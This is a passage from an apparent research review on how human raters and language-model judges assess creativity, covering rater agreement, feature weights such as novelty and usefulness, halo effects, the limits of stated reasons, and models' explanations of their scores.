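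Φ = σ²(responses) ÷ [σ²(responses) + (σ²(raters) + σ²(rest)) ÷ n]

Here σ²(responses) is the variance from real differences between responses, σ²(raters) is the variance from differences in how harshly raters score, and σ²(rest) is all other variance, including differences in taste. With invented variances of .30, .20 and .50, one rater's scores have a dependability of .30, and the average of five raters' scores has a dependability of .68. Unlike a correlation, this coefficient falls when raters differ in harshness.

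Long and Pang found low dependability in all three groups. The rationales and interviews showed that raters followed different procedures, used the scale differently and held different beliefs about what creativity is. Only the beliefs bear directly on which features raters value. A rater who never awards a 5 and one who awards many may value the same things, so low dependability exaggerates how much raters differ in the weight they give each feature.

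Experts can disagree just as badly. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five expert judges who taught haiku or language rated students' haiku, and their scores agreed so poorly (an ICC below .20) that the researchers left them out of the analysis. In *Development and validation of the scale of aesthetics and creativity in chess*, three expert-level players rated solutions to chess problems, with a Cronbach's alpha of .90 for correctness but only .63 for originality. By contrast, five experienced raters in *Are children really more creative than adults?* reached alphas between .79 and .98 on everyday uses and drawings. But they had first trained together on the criteria, which gave them a shared definition, and raters using the Consensual Assessment Technique are deliberately not given one.

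How much expertise a rater needs also depends on the field. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues compared how novices, recognized experts and "quasi-experts" (people with some experience in a field but no standing in it) rated short stories and a mousetrap design. Novices judged differently from experts, while quasi-experts seemed to be acceptable raters, at least for the stories. This gives some support to studies that use graduate students as raters, but less to those that use crowd workers with a loosely related degree.

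None of these figures shows how individual raters weigh one quality against another. *Evaluating Creativity* (Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya, 2022) estimated these weights by fitting a separate regression for each rater, predicting their creativity ratings from their novelty and usefulness ratings, all standardized. The 121 participants, recruited through Goldsmiths, University of London, or Prolific, were not experts. Each rated 48 uses for a table or a shoe, and 10 real proposals for reviving declining cities, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated all the ideas for novelty and usefulness before learning that they would also rate creativity.

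| Ideas rated | Weight on novelty: mean (standard deviation across raters) | Weight on usefulness: mean (standard deviation across raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a table or shoe | .48 (.33) | .08 (.33) |
| Urban planning proposals | .38 (.39) | .24 (.38) |

The spread among raters matters as much as the averages, because an AI judge that matched the average weight for usefulness could still differ a lot from individual raters. On the everyday uses, the average weight was .08, but a rater one standard deviation above the mean gave usefulness a weight of .41, and a rater one standard deviation below gave it −.25. The first rater treats practicality as part of creativity, while the second treats it as a sign of a dull idea.

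Part of this spread is noise, especially for the planning proposals, where each regression had only 10 ratings to estimate two weights. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues also fitted mixed-effects models, which analyze all the raters together and allow for noise in individual estimates. On the everyday uses, the spread fell only from .33 to .27 for novelty and .28 for usefulness, so most of it reflects real differences between raters. The average weight on usefulness was −.11 in the mixed model and .08 in the separate regressions, so its sign is uncertain, but it was small either way. Usefulness lowered creativity ratings for common uses and made almost no difference for novel ones.

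Context changed the weights more reliably than personality did. Raters gave usefulness more weight in the planning proposals, which someone might carry out, than in odd uses for a shoe. Raters who scored higher on openness, a trait linked to imagination and curiosity, gave more weight to novelty in the odd uses (*r* = .23) and to usefulness in the proposals (*r* = .20). Both correlations are small, and the study tested many others. Willingness to take risks had no detectable effect.

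The experienced raters in *Are children really more creative than adults?* also put novelty ahead of usefulness, as did 18 raters in a 2015 study by Diedrich and colleagues, cited by Lloyd-Cox and colleagues. Across about 5,000 ideas, the weights in Diedrich's study were .75 to .81 for novelty and .26 to .32 for usefulness. So the ranking of the two qualities is fairly consistent, but their relative weights change with the raters and the task.

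### Do people know what drives their scores?

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. They said that people who are asked for a reason offer a plausible theory about what would influence someone in their situation. That answer can be correct, but it is wrong when the real influence isn't obvious. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned position as a reason.

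Research on policy capturing is more encouraging, since the weights that judges report partly match those fitted to their judgments. In a 1971 review, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that judges overestimated how much they used minor cues and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. An expert who lists eight considerations may therefore be basing the score mostly on two.

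Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said they cared more about a quality, such as helpfulness or creativity, also rewarded it more when they rated chatbot responses. When the researchers used a text measure for each quality, such as variety of vocabulary for creativity, one standard deviation of extra stated importance changed the measure's weight by 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which was indistinguishable from zero. When they instead used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response, the change was 0.93 points. People's stated priorities did correspond to qualities that other people perceived in the models, but the simple text measures missed them.

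Participants' reasons for individual choices followed the same pattern. After each conversation, they rated how well their favorite response did on each quality and how much that quality had mattered to their choice. They tended to call a quality more important when they thought the response did well on it (a standardized coefficient of .55), but the importance they reported was barely related to the response's relative length (.03). Yet of all the measured features, length had the strongest association with the ratings, at 5.6 points per standard deviation.

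The participants' reasons could still be true. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual, so someone may honestly choose a response for being informative when its length created that impression. Such a reason describes the judgment correctly at one level but leaves out the feature that a researcher would need to edit to change the score.

Consistency doesn't prove that people's stated reasons are accurate either. When the researchers split each person's conversations into two random halves, the reasons from the two halves correlated at .55 to .76. But there were too few ratings to fit reliable feature weights, which correlated at only .02 on average, so the researchers couldn't check those stable reasons against people's behavior.

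Concrete statements were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations did reward length less. Experts might also reveal more if researchers asked them about specific properties, such as sentence length, rather than "voice". But these participants were not experts, and there is little direct evidence for creative work. Chen and colleagues cite *LiteraryTaste*, a 2025 study by Chung and colleagues in which 60 readers described their taste in reading and then each picked the text they preferred from 100 pairs of creative texts. The descriptions were of limited use for predicting the choices.

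Some of the expert writers came to doubt their own criteria. A few weeks after the fiction experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 for about an hour each. They had first sent the writers examples in which they had preferred an AI excerpt to another writer's work. The researchers coded the transcripts separately and then together, and one theme they identified was a mismatch between the criteria writers had used and the ones they said they valued. One writer admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more distinctive one. Readability is close to what the lay judges said they wanted. However, the writer said this after learning that the preferred text was AI-generated, and so had a good motive for disowning the choice. Researchers have to treat this explanation with the same caution as any other stated reason.

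### Preferences that written criteria miss

Even an expert with perfect self-insight might be unable to put everything they know into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of what people reward in creative work isn't captured by written criteria. They collected 317 million existing judgments of 2.8 million texts, rather than asking people for reasons. The texts came from seven fields, including fiction, humor, mathematics and academic research. They turned the judgments, which included readers' votes, acceptance decisions and prizes, into 42 prediction tasks.

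They divide a preference into four parts:

preference = V + A + T + noise

- V is the verifiable part, which a computer program can check. For a story, that might be paragraph structure.
- A is the articulable part, which a program can't check but a written criterion can describe well enough for a language model to score. One criterion for stories is that the rhythm holds when someone reads them aloud.
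- T is what remains of the shared preference. A model can learn it from examples of what people chose, but the programs and written criteria don't capture it.
- Noise includes purely personal taste.

For each task, the researchers trained three predictors. The first used only the programs' results. The second also used scores on the written criteria. The third read the text itself and learned directly from people's choices. The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so guessing scores .5. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is then

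articulated share = (AUC of second predictor − .5) ÷ (AUC of third predictor − .5)

In predicting upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the second predictor scored .665 and the third scored .792. These scores are .165 and .292 above .5, so the articulated share is .165 ÷ .292, or 57%, which leaves 43% for T.

A poor list of criteria would also leave a large remainder, so the researchers worked hard on the list. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria, refined the wording of each one and kept going until new criteria stopped helping. With 8 criteria the second predictor scored .607, and with 144 it scored .665. To estimate what they had still missed, they borrowed a technique that ecologists use to count unseen species. If a new catch contains mostly familiar species, few are left to find. In the same way,

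value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ ÷ (1 − μ)

where G is the improvement from the latest round of proposals and μ is the chance that the next proposal will be new. If the latest round added .004 and one proposal in five was new, for example, the undiscovered criteria would be worth at most .001. The formula assumes that the most valuable criteria tend to turn up first, so the researchers also calculated how valuable a single late discovery would have to be to close the gap. For the Reddit stories, they estimated that the second predictor could never exceed about .668.

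The third predictor's score might have been inflated, since it could learn from clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of a post. The researchers looked for such clues and removed their influence, which lowered its score on the stories toward an estimated floor of .73. Combining that floor with the .668 ceiling for the criteria reduces the unexplained share from 43% to about 27%. A gap remains, but its size depends on the corrections.

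Spangher and colleagues found the largest gaps in creative writing and peer review, where they put the unexplained share at 34–39%. In peer review, criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptance decisions and 58% for citations. In fiction, the result depended heavily on who was judging. The 43% figure comes from Reddit voters, while lists of the best stories chosen by experts showed no gap. Across 28 tasks, gaps tended to be larger when more people contributed to each decision (ρ = .46). The gap in fiction therefore seems to reflect the shifting taste of a large crowd more than the unspoken knowledge of trained editors.

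To see what the criteria had missed, two people compared texts that the full predictor rated much higher than the criteria-based one with texts where the gap was small. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a novel approach. In AI-written stories, the criteria-based predictor favored rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the full predictor favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Fiction experts use all of these terms, so some of the "inarticulable" preference is easy to name but hard for a language model to score from a written description.

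The researchers interpreted the gap by ruling out other explanations, and they state that they haven't shown it to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, so a good editor's checklist might capture more than the automatic criteria did. The predictors were built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers estimated that an ideal model for scoring the criteria would improve the second predictor by at most .031, but they extrapolated from models that are now old.

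### Matching experts' words or their practice

Experts don't share a single weighting of features that an AI judge could match. Writers respond to different things than lay readers, and a rater can give usefulness positive or negative weight. The same person may also weigh it differently for a shoe and a city plan. A comparison with "experts" therefore has to state which experts, which task, and whether the standard is what they say they look for or how they score.

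The last choice can change the result considerably. A rater might claim to value novelty and usefulness equally but actually use the average weights from Lloyd-Cox and colleagues, .48 for novelty and .08 for usefulness. In the ratings that Orwig and colleagues collected, novelty and effectiveness correlated at −.39. With that correlation, a model that weighted the two equally would correlate at only .68 with the rater's scores, even without noise. A model that used .48 and .08 would match the scores perfectly, but anyone who compared its weights with the rater's account would conclude that the weights were wrong.

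Spangher and colleagues observed something similar in real decisions. When the criteria-based predictor and the full predictor chose different papers from the same group, reviewers had accepted the full predictor's choice about twice as often as the other one. For story upvotes, the ratio was 1.5 to 1. The full predictor matched people's decisions more often because it used information that the written criteria left out. A model trained on experts' scores can also use that kind of information, while a model prompted with their rubric may use their terms and still choose different work.

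## Comparing ratings of component qualities with the overall score

Researchers can have judges rate each response's overall creativity and its component qualities, such as rarity and cleverness, instead of asking for their reasons. They then check which component ratings correlate most strongly with the overall score. If the experts' overall scores correlated mainly with cleverness and a model's mainly with rarity, the experts and the model would seem to be judging different things, even if their overall scores agreed closely.

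Lloyd-Cox and colleagues used a version of this method to estimate how people weigh novelty against usefulness. It is even easier to use on language models, which can rate any number of qualities in every response, but the correlations are hard to interpret.

### What a correlation between two ratings means

In policy capturing, the researcher measures the features independently of the judge, for instance by counting words. Here the same judge gives both the component ratings and the overall score. An originality score may correlate with a cleverness rating because the judge rewarded cleverness, or because the judge liked the response in general and rated it highly on everything. Psychologists call the second case the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in human raters in 1920.

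Suppose a judge's rating of any one quality is a sum of three parts:

rating = quality + h × impression + noise

The qualities have nothing to do with each other or with the general impression, and each of them has a variance of 1, as does the impression. The number h is the strength of the halo, and the noise has a variance of e². Ratings of two unrelated qualities will then correlate at

r = h² ÷ (1 + h² + e²)

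Without noise, a halo of h = 1 produces a correlation of .50, and h = 3 produces .90. Adding noise with a variance of 5 lowers the .90 to .60. Two judges with the same halo can therefore have very different correlations if one is less consistent. This matters because people's ratings are usually much noisier than a model's.

### Facets of originality in design solutions

Laverghetta and colleagues used the method on solutions to the engineering design problems described earlier. On Prolific, they recruited 80 people with science or engineering degrees and kept 72 after excluding those who reported using AI, gave every solution the same rating or failed other checks. Of these, 35 saw only the problem and the solutions they had to rate. The other 37 first saw three example solutions to the same problem, with originality scores of 1, 3 and 5.

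Each person rated a solution's originality from 1 to 5, explained the rating in a sentence or two, and then rated its uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, rated the same solutions with similar instructions, again with and without the examples.

The people's four ratings all correlated moderately with one another, at .45 to .67. Originality correlated more strongly with cleverness, and less strongly with remoteness and uncommonness, in the group that saw examples than in the group that didn't. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that people without examples had to search their memories for solutions to compare with, which made them think more about rarity.

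The models' ratings looked different. Without examples, GPT-4o mini's originality scores correlated much more strongly with remoteness and uncommonness than with cleverness. With examples, the correlations rose for all three facets, some to .99, and the differences among them largely disappeared. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed similar trends, though many of its correlations were weaker.

The examples also made the models more accurate, raising their correlation with the engineers' consensus from .60 and .67 to .74 and .76. The people were about as accurate with examples (.47) as without (.44). So the models predicted originality better with examples even though they distinguished less between its facets, which Laverghetta and colleagues describe as better predictive validity combined with weaker construct validity.

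Facet ratings this similar are nearly useless for estimating weights. If two facets each correlate at .99 with originality, they must correlate with each other at .96 or more. The variance of each estimated weight would then be at least 12 times what it would be if the facets were uncorrelated, so it would be hard to tell from a regression which of the two the model had relied on.

### Do people and models prefer different facets?

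The study's statistics support the merging of the facets much more strongly than they support the common reading that people judge originality by cleverness while models judge it by remoteness and uncommonness.

To compare people who did and didn't see examples, Laverghetta and colleagues used Fisher's test for the difference between two correlations:

z = (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) ÷ √(1 ÷ (n₁ − 3) + 1 ÷ (n₂ − 3))

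The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, puts correlations on a scale where differences have a known margin of error, and n is the number of ratings in each group. A z value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation with originality changed significantly for only one of the three facets, remoteness (z = −2.96). With 455 ratings in one group and 481 in the other, a drop from .60 to .46 would give about this z value. The increase for cleverness and the decrease for uncommonness could both be due to chance.

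Even the result for remoteness is less certain than it looks. The formula treats the 936 ratings as independent, but they came from 72 people, who gave about 13 each. A rater's habits affect all of that person's ratings, so the ratings contain less information than 936 independent ones would.

Whether the models appear to neglect cleverness also depends on the statistic. Laverghetta and colleagues repeated the analysis with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often two ratings match exactly than they would by chance. Cleverness was still the weakest facet for GPT-4o mini, but the result reversed for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

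The two statistics can disagree because kappa, unlike a correlation, depends on the level of the ratings. If a model always rated remoteness one point higher than originality, the two ratings would never match, and kappa would be zero or negative despite a perfect correlation. If a model seems to favor one facet under kappa and another under correlation, that preference is weak evidence about what the model relies on.

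### How much of the merging is real?

The finding that the facets merged is better supported, because correlations and kappas both rose sharply with examples in both models. It is less clear how much worse the models were than people at distinguishing the facets.

Single human ratings are noisy, which lowers the correlations between them. If people's repeat ratings of the same solutions correlated at .70, correcting for attenuation would raise the human correlations from .45–.67 to .64–.96. The models ran at a temperature of 0, which makes their output nearly repeatable, so noise lowered their correlations only a little.

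Differences in harshness between raters have the opposite effect, raising the human correlations. This is because the analysis pooled everyone's ratings, and a lenient rater tends to give higher ratings on all four scales than a harsh one. To separate harshness from noise, researchers would need the same people to rate some solutions more than once.

The prompt may also have encouraged the model to merge the ratings. In a single reply, the model had to rate originality, uncommonness, remoteness and cleverness, in that order, and then give an explanation. A language model generates each word based on everything before it, so the originality score could influence the facet ratings that followed. People also rated originality first, but they wrote an explanation before rating the facets.

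The examples may have made this worse, because they came with only originality scores. They showed what a 1, a 3 and a 5 for originality looked like, but not how a clever solution differs from an uncommon one. The models could have learned to score originality better and then reused that score for the facets. Laverghetta and colleagues didn't test other prompts or examples, and they acknowledge that the prompt's structure may have affected the results. But they point out that the models' facet ratings were more strongly correlated than people's even without examples.

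Even if a model's facet ratings merged completely, its originality score could still be valid. The model might judge originality well but be unable to rate its components separately, just as a good wine taster might be bad at estimating acidity. The facet ratings would then be useless for explaining the model's reasons.

The human facet ratings came from the Prolific group, not from the engineers whose consensus counted as the correct answer. So the study compares the models with educated non-specialists, and how the engineers weighed cleverness against rarity is unknown.

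### The written explanations

Laverghetta and colleagues also compared the explanations that people and models gave for their originality scores. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet label every explanation for five properties: whether it was about the past or the future, whether it mentioned perceiving something, whether its reasoning was analytical or intuitive, whether it made comparisons, and whether it referred to cleverness.

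People who hadn't seen examples made more comparisons than those who had, which fits the idea that they were searching their memories. According to GPT-4o's labels, they also used more analytical language, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels showed no significant difference. The two groups did not detectably differ in how often they referred to cleverness. If examples had shifted people's attention toward cleverness, one might expect the people who saw them to mention it more.

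The models' explanations were more uniform than people's. Some properties never appeared in any of a model's explanations, which didn't happen with people. GPT-4o mini's explanations were more consistently analytical and more formulaic, while people's were shorter and more personal, such as a comment that an idea used "gamification and behavioral conditioning in an interesting way". The model's explanations also mentioned facets without prompting. Its explanation of the originality score for the lock-screen flashcards described the approach as clever and included the remark that the idea's familiarity "affects its remoteness".

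Laverghetta and colleagues took remarks like these as further evidence that the models confuse the facets with originality. But the same prompt had just defined all three facets and asked for ratings on them, so the model's use of the words isn't surprising. The prompt also requested an explanation "from an engineering perspective", which could account for much of the analytical tone. However, the people were similarly asked to draw on their training, and many still wrote informally.

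The labeling also has problems. The question about time allowed only two answers, past or future, although many explanations are in the present tense. The two models' labels agreed moderately to strongly (Cramér's V of .55 to .80 for the human explanations), but two language models can make the same mistakes. For GPT-4o mini's explanations, their labels gave conflicting results on three of the five properties. The analysis is therefore better evidence of how people and models write than of what determined their scores. Finding out whether a model's explanation names the real basis of its score requires other kinds of evidence.

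### What creativity goes with in short stories

Tutone and colleagues applied the method to more qualities. Each of their 200 stories received ratings from 1 to 5 for overall creativity and for ten other qualities, including novelty, surprise, value and elaboration (defined as richness of detail and depth of development).

The human ratings came from 115 volunteers, including professors, researchers, students and people outside universities. About two thirds had a degree, and 91% were native speakers of Italian, so the stories were available in Italian as well as English. The volunteers completed 441 evaluations. The AI judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024.

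People's creativity ratings correlated with all ten other qualities, most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. Llama's creativity scores correlated most strongly with elaboration, and had no detectable relationship with surprise or usefulness (how well the story fit its prompt).

Elaboration was also the quality on which Llama's ratings agreed most with people's, though the correlation was only τ = .31, compared with .01 for surprise. Elaboration may be easier for a model to judge because the amount of detail is visible in the text, while surprise depends on what a reader expected. Elaboration also seems to affect the scores of very short answers. When Domanti and colleagues reduced each of ChatGPT-4o's alternative uses to its core idea, the mean originality score fell from 3.49 to 2.06.

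But the distribution of Llama's scores makes its correlations hard to trust.

| Quality | People's mean, human stories | People's mean, AI stories | Llama's mean, human stories | Llama's mean, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
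| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Llama gave the AI-written stories higher scores on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story a perfect 5 on six of those qualities. People saw little difference between the two sets of stories, rating the AI stories significantly higher only for elaboration and authenticity.

Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but the stories came from five newer models by other companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, not from Llama. If the preference is a bias, it must be for the kind of prose language models produce in general.

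Llama gave all 100 AI stories the same creativity score, and its scores for the 100 human stories fell short of a perfect 5 by only about ten points in total. Probably no more than about ten stories account for most of that shortfall, so Llama's creativity score correlates with a quality only if those few stories also scored low on that quality. A different handful of weak stories might have produced different correlations, and creativity may have shown no correlation with surprise mainly because both scores were near the top of the scale.

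The prompt may have contributed to the high scores Llama gave. People used a scale from "poor" to "excellent", but Llama's prompt defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A competent story can contain clear evidence of creativity without being excellent. Giving Llama the human scale, or asking it to choose the more creative of two stories, would have been a fairer test of which qualities its judgments follow.

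### Halo effects and separate calls

Tutone and colleagues first asked Llama to score all 11 qualities in one reply. In preliminary tests, the scores were so strongly correlated that they hardly distinguished a well-written but derivative story from a rough but inventive one. To keep the scores distinct, the researchers switched to separate calls, in which the model saw the story and the definition of one quality, but none of its other scores. They don't report whether this reduced the correlation.

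The high correlations in the preliminary tests suggest that collecting all the ratings in one reply may also have caused some of the merging in Laverghetta and colleagues' study. But the story study's switch to separate calls meant that the AI judges followed a different procedure from the human volunteers, who filled in all 11 ratings for a story together. Halo could therefore partly explain why the volunteers' creativity ratings correlated with every other quality.

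Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested halo more carefully, using essay grading. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays using guides condensed from the official scoring materials. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and were mostly much newer than those in the creativity studies. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so raw correlations between sub-scores exaggerate halo. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the competency and the harshness of the judge, then measured halo as the average correlation between the prediction errors for different competencies.

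When a model gave its sub-scores in a single call, they shared a common impression, or halo. Scoring each competency in its own call cut this halo by half. There was no credible evidence that the models showed more halo than trained human graders. An initial comparison suggested they might, but it used different sets of essays. When models and humans were compared on the same grading scales, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

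The essay result may not apply to creative ideas, because the material is different and a grading guide separates grammar from argument more clearly than a one-line definition separates uncommonness from remoteness. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that models are inherently worse than people at telling qualities apart. The near-perfect correlations in the design study may be specific to two old, small models and one prompt.

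*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 critique of AI judges, reports that these judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

The halo effect is a failure of what *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* calls discriminant validity, the principle that measures of different things should give different results. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion as its main method. Separate calls can't remove the halo effect entirely, because a model may form the same general impression every time it reads the text.

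### Weights that change with the task

Some evidence, however, suggests that an AI judge can distinguish between qualities and weigh them sensibly. *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence* (Addis, Attanasi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 on 30 works by professionals in the cultural and creative industries. The works came from an experiment in Strasbourg in 2015 and 2016, in which each person had 15 minutes to draw a picture that included a given set of shapes, write a story that included ten given words, or find a way to get from 27 to 6 with at least two arithmetical operations.

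Four human judges had scored the works for creativity from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Two were master's students writing theses on creativity and innovation management, one was a postdoctoral researcher in experimental economics, and one was a professional artist with experience in theater and film. ChatGPT scored each work 20 times. The rank correlation between its average scores and the judges' was .89 for drawings, .54 for arithmetic and .55 for stories. The judges also agreed with each other most about the drawings.

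In a second round, ChatGPT rated four components from 1 to 5 along with overall creativity. The components were fluency (the number of relevant ideas), flexibility (the variety of ideas or approaches), originality and elaboration. Addis and colleagues then estimated how many points the overall score rose for each extra point on one component, holding the others constant.

| Task | Fluency | Flexibility | Originality | Elaboration |
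|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | .40 | .24 | .46 | .56 |
| Arithmetic | .54 | .49 | .46 | .36 |
| Story | .69 | .34 | .59 | .25 |

Elaboration had the largest weight for drawings and the smallest for stories, while fluency had more weight for stories than for drawings. Addis and colleagues conclude that the model applies a coherent, multidimensional idea of creativity and adapts it to the task. If so, the model resembles the people in Lloyd-Cox and colleagues' study, who gave usefulness more weight in city planning than in odd uses for a shoe.

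The weights are much less certain than they would be with 600 independent ratings. The regressions treated the ratings as independent, but they were repeated ratings of 30 works, and the model gave each work nearly the same scores every time. Each row of the table is therefore based on ten different works. By Dawes's rule of thumb, a regression on four features would need 60 to 80.

Addis and colleagues also ran a version of the analysis that compared each work only with itself across the 20 runs. Originality then had the largest weight in all three tasks, at .57 to .67. The weight on elaboration was still lower for stories (.31) than for drawings (.49). But this version shows only that when the model rated a work's originality higher than usual, it also tended to give that work a higher overall score. The model may simply have been keeping each work's scores consistent, since it returned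 all five in one table.

A mechanical rule would produce similar results. Adding four ratings from 1 to 5 and dividing by two gives a score between 2 and 10, with a weight of .50 on each component. In the regression that pooled all three tasks, the weights were between .39 and .54, and the four components explained 94% of the variation in the overall score. ChatGPT may have based its overall score on four aspects of each work, or it may have generated a number roughly consistent with the four ratings.

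Asking the model to rate the components also seems to have somewhat changed how it ranked the works. Its average overall scores in the two rounds correlated at .79, which Addis and colleagues regard as reassuringly high. But the 20 runs within each round were almost perfectly consistent, so noise can't explain much of the difference between rounds. Weights estimated in the second round may therefore not describe how the model scored creativity in the first.

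The human judges never rated the components, so there would be no human weights to compare with ChatGPT's even if ChatGPT's were exact. The study therefore can't show that the model relies on the same qualities as the judges it agreed with.

### Novelty and context

The claim that models recognize novelty but miss an idea's context comes from Lyu, Kim and colleagues' *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026). They tested six models: GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek V3, ERNIE 3.5-8K, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All six are from 2025 or earlier, and most are cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their best models.

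Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use in judging creativity. The researchers first asked each model to rate, in the abstract, how important each standard was "to a product being creative", on a scale from 1 to 7. Standards related to novelty averaged 6.07, those related to enjoyment and artistry 5.22, and usefulness 4.13. Contextual standards, such as a well-known brand or mass-market appeal, had the lowest average, 2.83.

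Lyu and colleagues report that the models shared 17 of the 26 human standards, which is the number with an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. But their stated rule requires the whole 95% confidence interval to be above the midpoint, and by their figures only 11 standards meet it. Either way, these ratings are like an expert's statements about what matters in general, and such statements are a poor guide to how people score.

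Three trained evaluators and the six models also scored 1,103 ideas for solving business problems and saving water. The models' average scores correlated with the evaluators' at .50, or about .59 after correcting for disagreement among the evaluators. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast, which had endorsed the most standards (20 each), had the highest correlations with the evaluators' scores, at .52 and .49. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had endorsed 12 and 11, both correlated at .41.

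This fits the idea that a judge with broader standards comes closer to human judgment. But six models are too few to establish it, because they differ in many other ways that could affect their scores. The comparison also doesn't show which standards the evaluators applied, because they gave only overall ratings.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Lyu and colleagues. They wrote descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and added a sentence of context to some of them, for example about the brand's prestige. The 1,195 participants, recruited on Prolific, each rated one product's creativity from 1 to 7, and the models rated every version.

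The added sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01, which was indistinguishable from zero. None of the six models changed its ratings significantly. Because the product stayed the same, this directly tests whether raters relied on the added information, which correlations between ratings can't do.

The difference came from three of the five kinds of context. People gave higher ratings to products that seemed fashionable (by 0.33 points), had a prestigious brand (0.29) or were aimed at a mass market (0.16). People and models did not differ significantly when the context was social approval or the credibility of the source.

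The design may also have exaggerated the effect on people. Participants had to pick out from a list the contextual sentence they had read, apparently before they rated the product, and the researchers excluded those who got it wrong. That drew attention to the sentence and removed people who hadn't noticed it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that ignoring a brand name could be an advantage in screening research proposals, where the applicant's status shouldn't count, and a disadvantage in choosing products to sell. The human participants in the experiment were members of the public, and the three trained evaluators didn't take part. Experts might also have ignored the brand, in which case the models would be closer to them than to the public.

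## Reading the reasons an AI judge gives

Researchers can ask an AI judge to explain its score. The explanation can be much more specific than a rating of cleverness or elaboration, because the judge can quote a metaphor as a strength or name a cliché as a weakness. But the judge can also praise a metaphor that had no effect on the score. How much an explanation can reveal about how the judge reached its score depends partly on whether the judge writes it before or after the score.

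### Justifications, reasoning and marked passages

Many AI judges give a score first and then justify it, as the models in Laverghetta and colleagues' study did. The justification can't have influenced the score, and it has to fit the score already given. It may still be right, because the model may have used the property it names to produce the score, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they give a score, and this text can affect the score because the model uses it as context when generating the number. But the model may already have been likely to give a 4, say, and then generated reasoning to fit that score. The reasoning may also omit something that affected the score. Comparing the same model's scores with reasoning on and off shows whether reasoning changes them, but not which sentences are responsible.

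A researcher can also ask the judge to mark the passages that count for or against a response. Marked passages are the easiest kind of reason to check, because the researcher can confirm that a quoted phrase appears in the response, compare two judges' marks directly, or delete the phrase and ask for a new score. However, marks can't capture properties of the whole text, such as length or pace, and two judges can mark the same sentence for opposite reasons.

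### Reasoning about images and sketches

Orwig and Beaty analyzed the reasoning that models wrote before rating visual creativity. In March and April 2026, they had six models rate the AI-generated images and sketches from 1 to 5 without reasoning. Three of the models then rated everything again with reasoning. The table gives each model's correlation with the trained human raters and how much that correlation changed with reasoning.

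| Model | AI-generated images | Sketches | Change with reasoning, images | Change with reasoning, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | .68 | .68 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | .66 | .55 | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | .64 | .60 | +.012 | −.005 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | .64 | .57 | −.075 | −.065 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | .61 | .29 | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-5v Turbo | .57 | .49 | −.002 | −.018 |

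Part of the agreement on sketches came from the amount of drawing on the page. Holding that constant lowered Gemini's correlation from .68 to .56 and GPT-5.4 Mini's from .29 to .17. Doing so made almost no difference on the AI-generated images.

Turning on reasoning changed the models' individual ratings but didn't improve their agreement with people. Each model's ratings with and without reasoning correlated at only .68 to .76 for the images and .51 to .67 for the sketches. The change may have come from the reasoning itself or from something else about running in that mode.

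To find out what the models wrote about, Orwig and Beaty split the reasoning into 562,053 sentences. They had three language models from other developers sort each sentence into a category, and used the majority category. The three agreed fairly well, with kappas of .69 to .81.

| What the sentence does | AI-generated images | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Describes what is in the picture | 19.9% | 37.8% |
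| Judges originality | 32.5% | 27.2% |
| Judges quality, such as composition or polish | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Places the picture on the 1-to-5 scale | 23.3% | 16.8% |
| Other | 12.1% | 15.3% |

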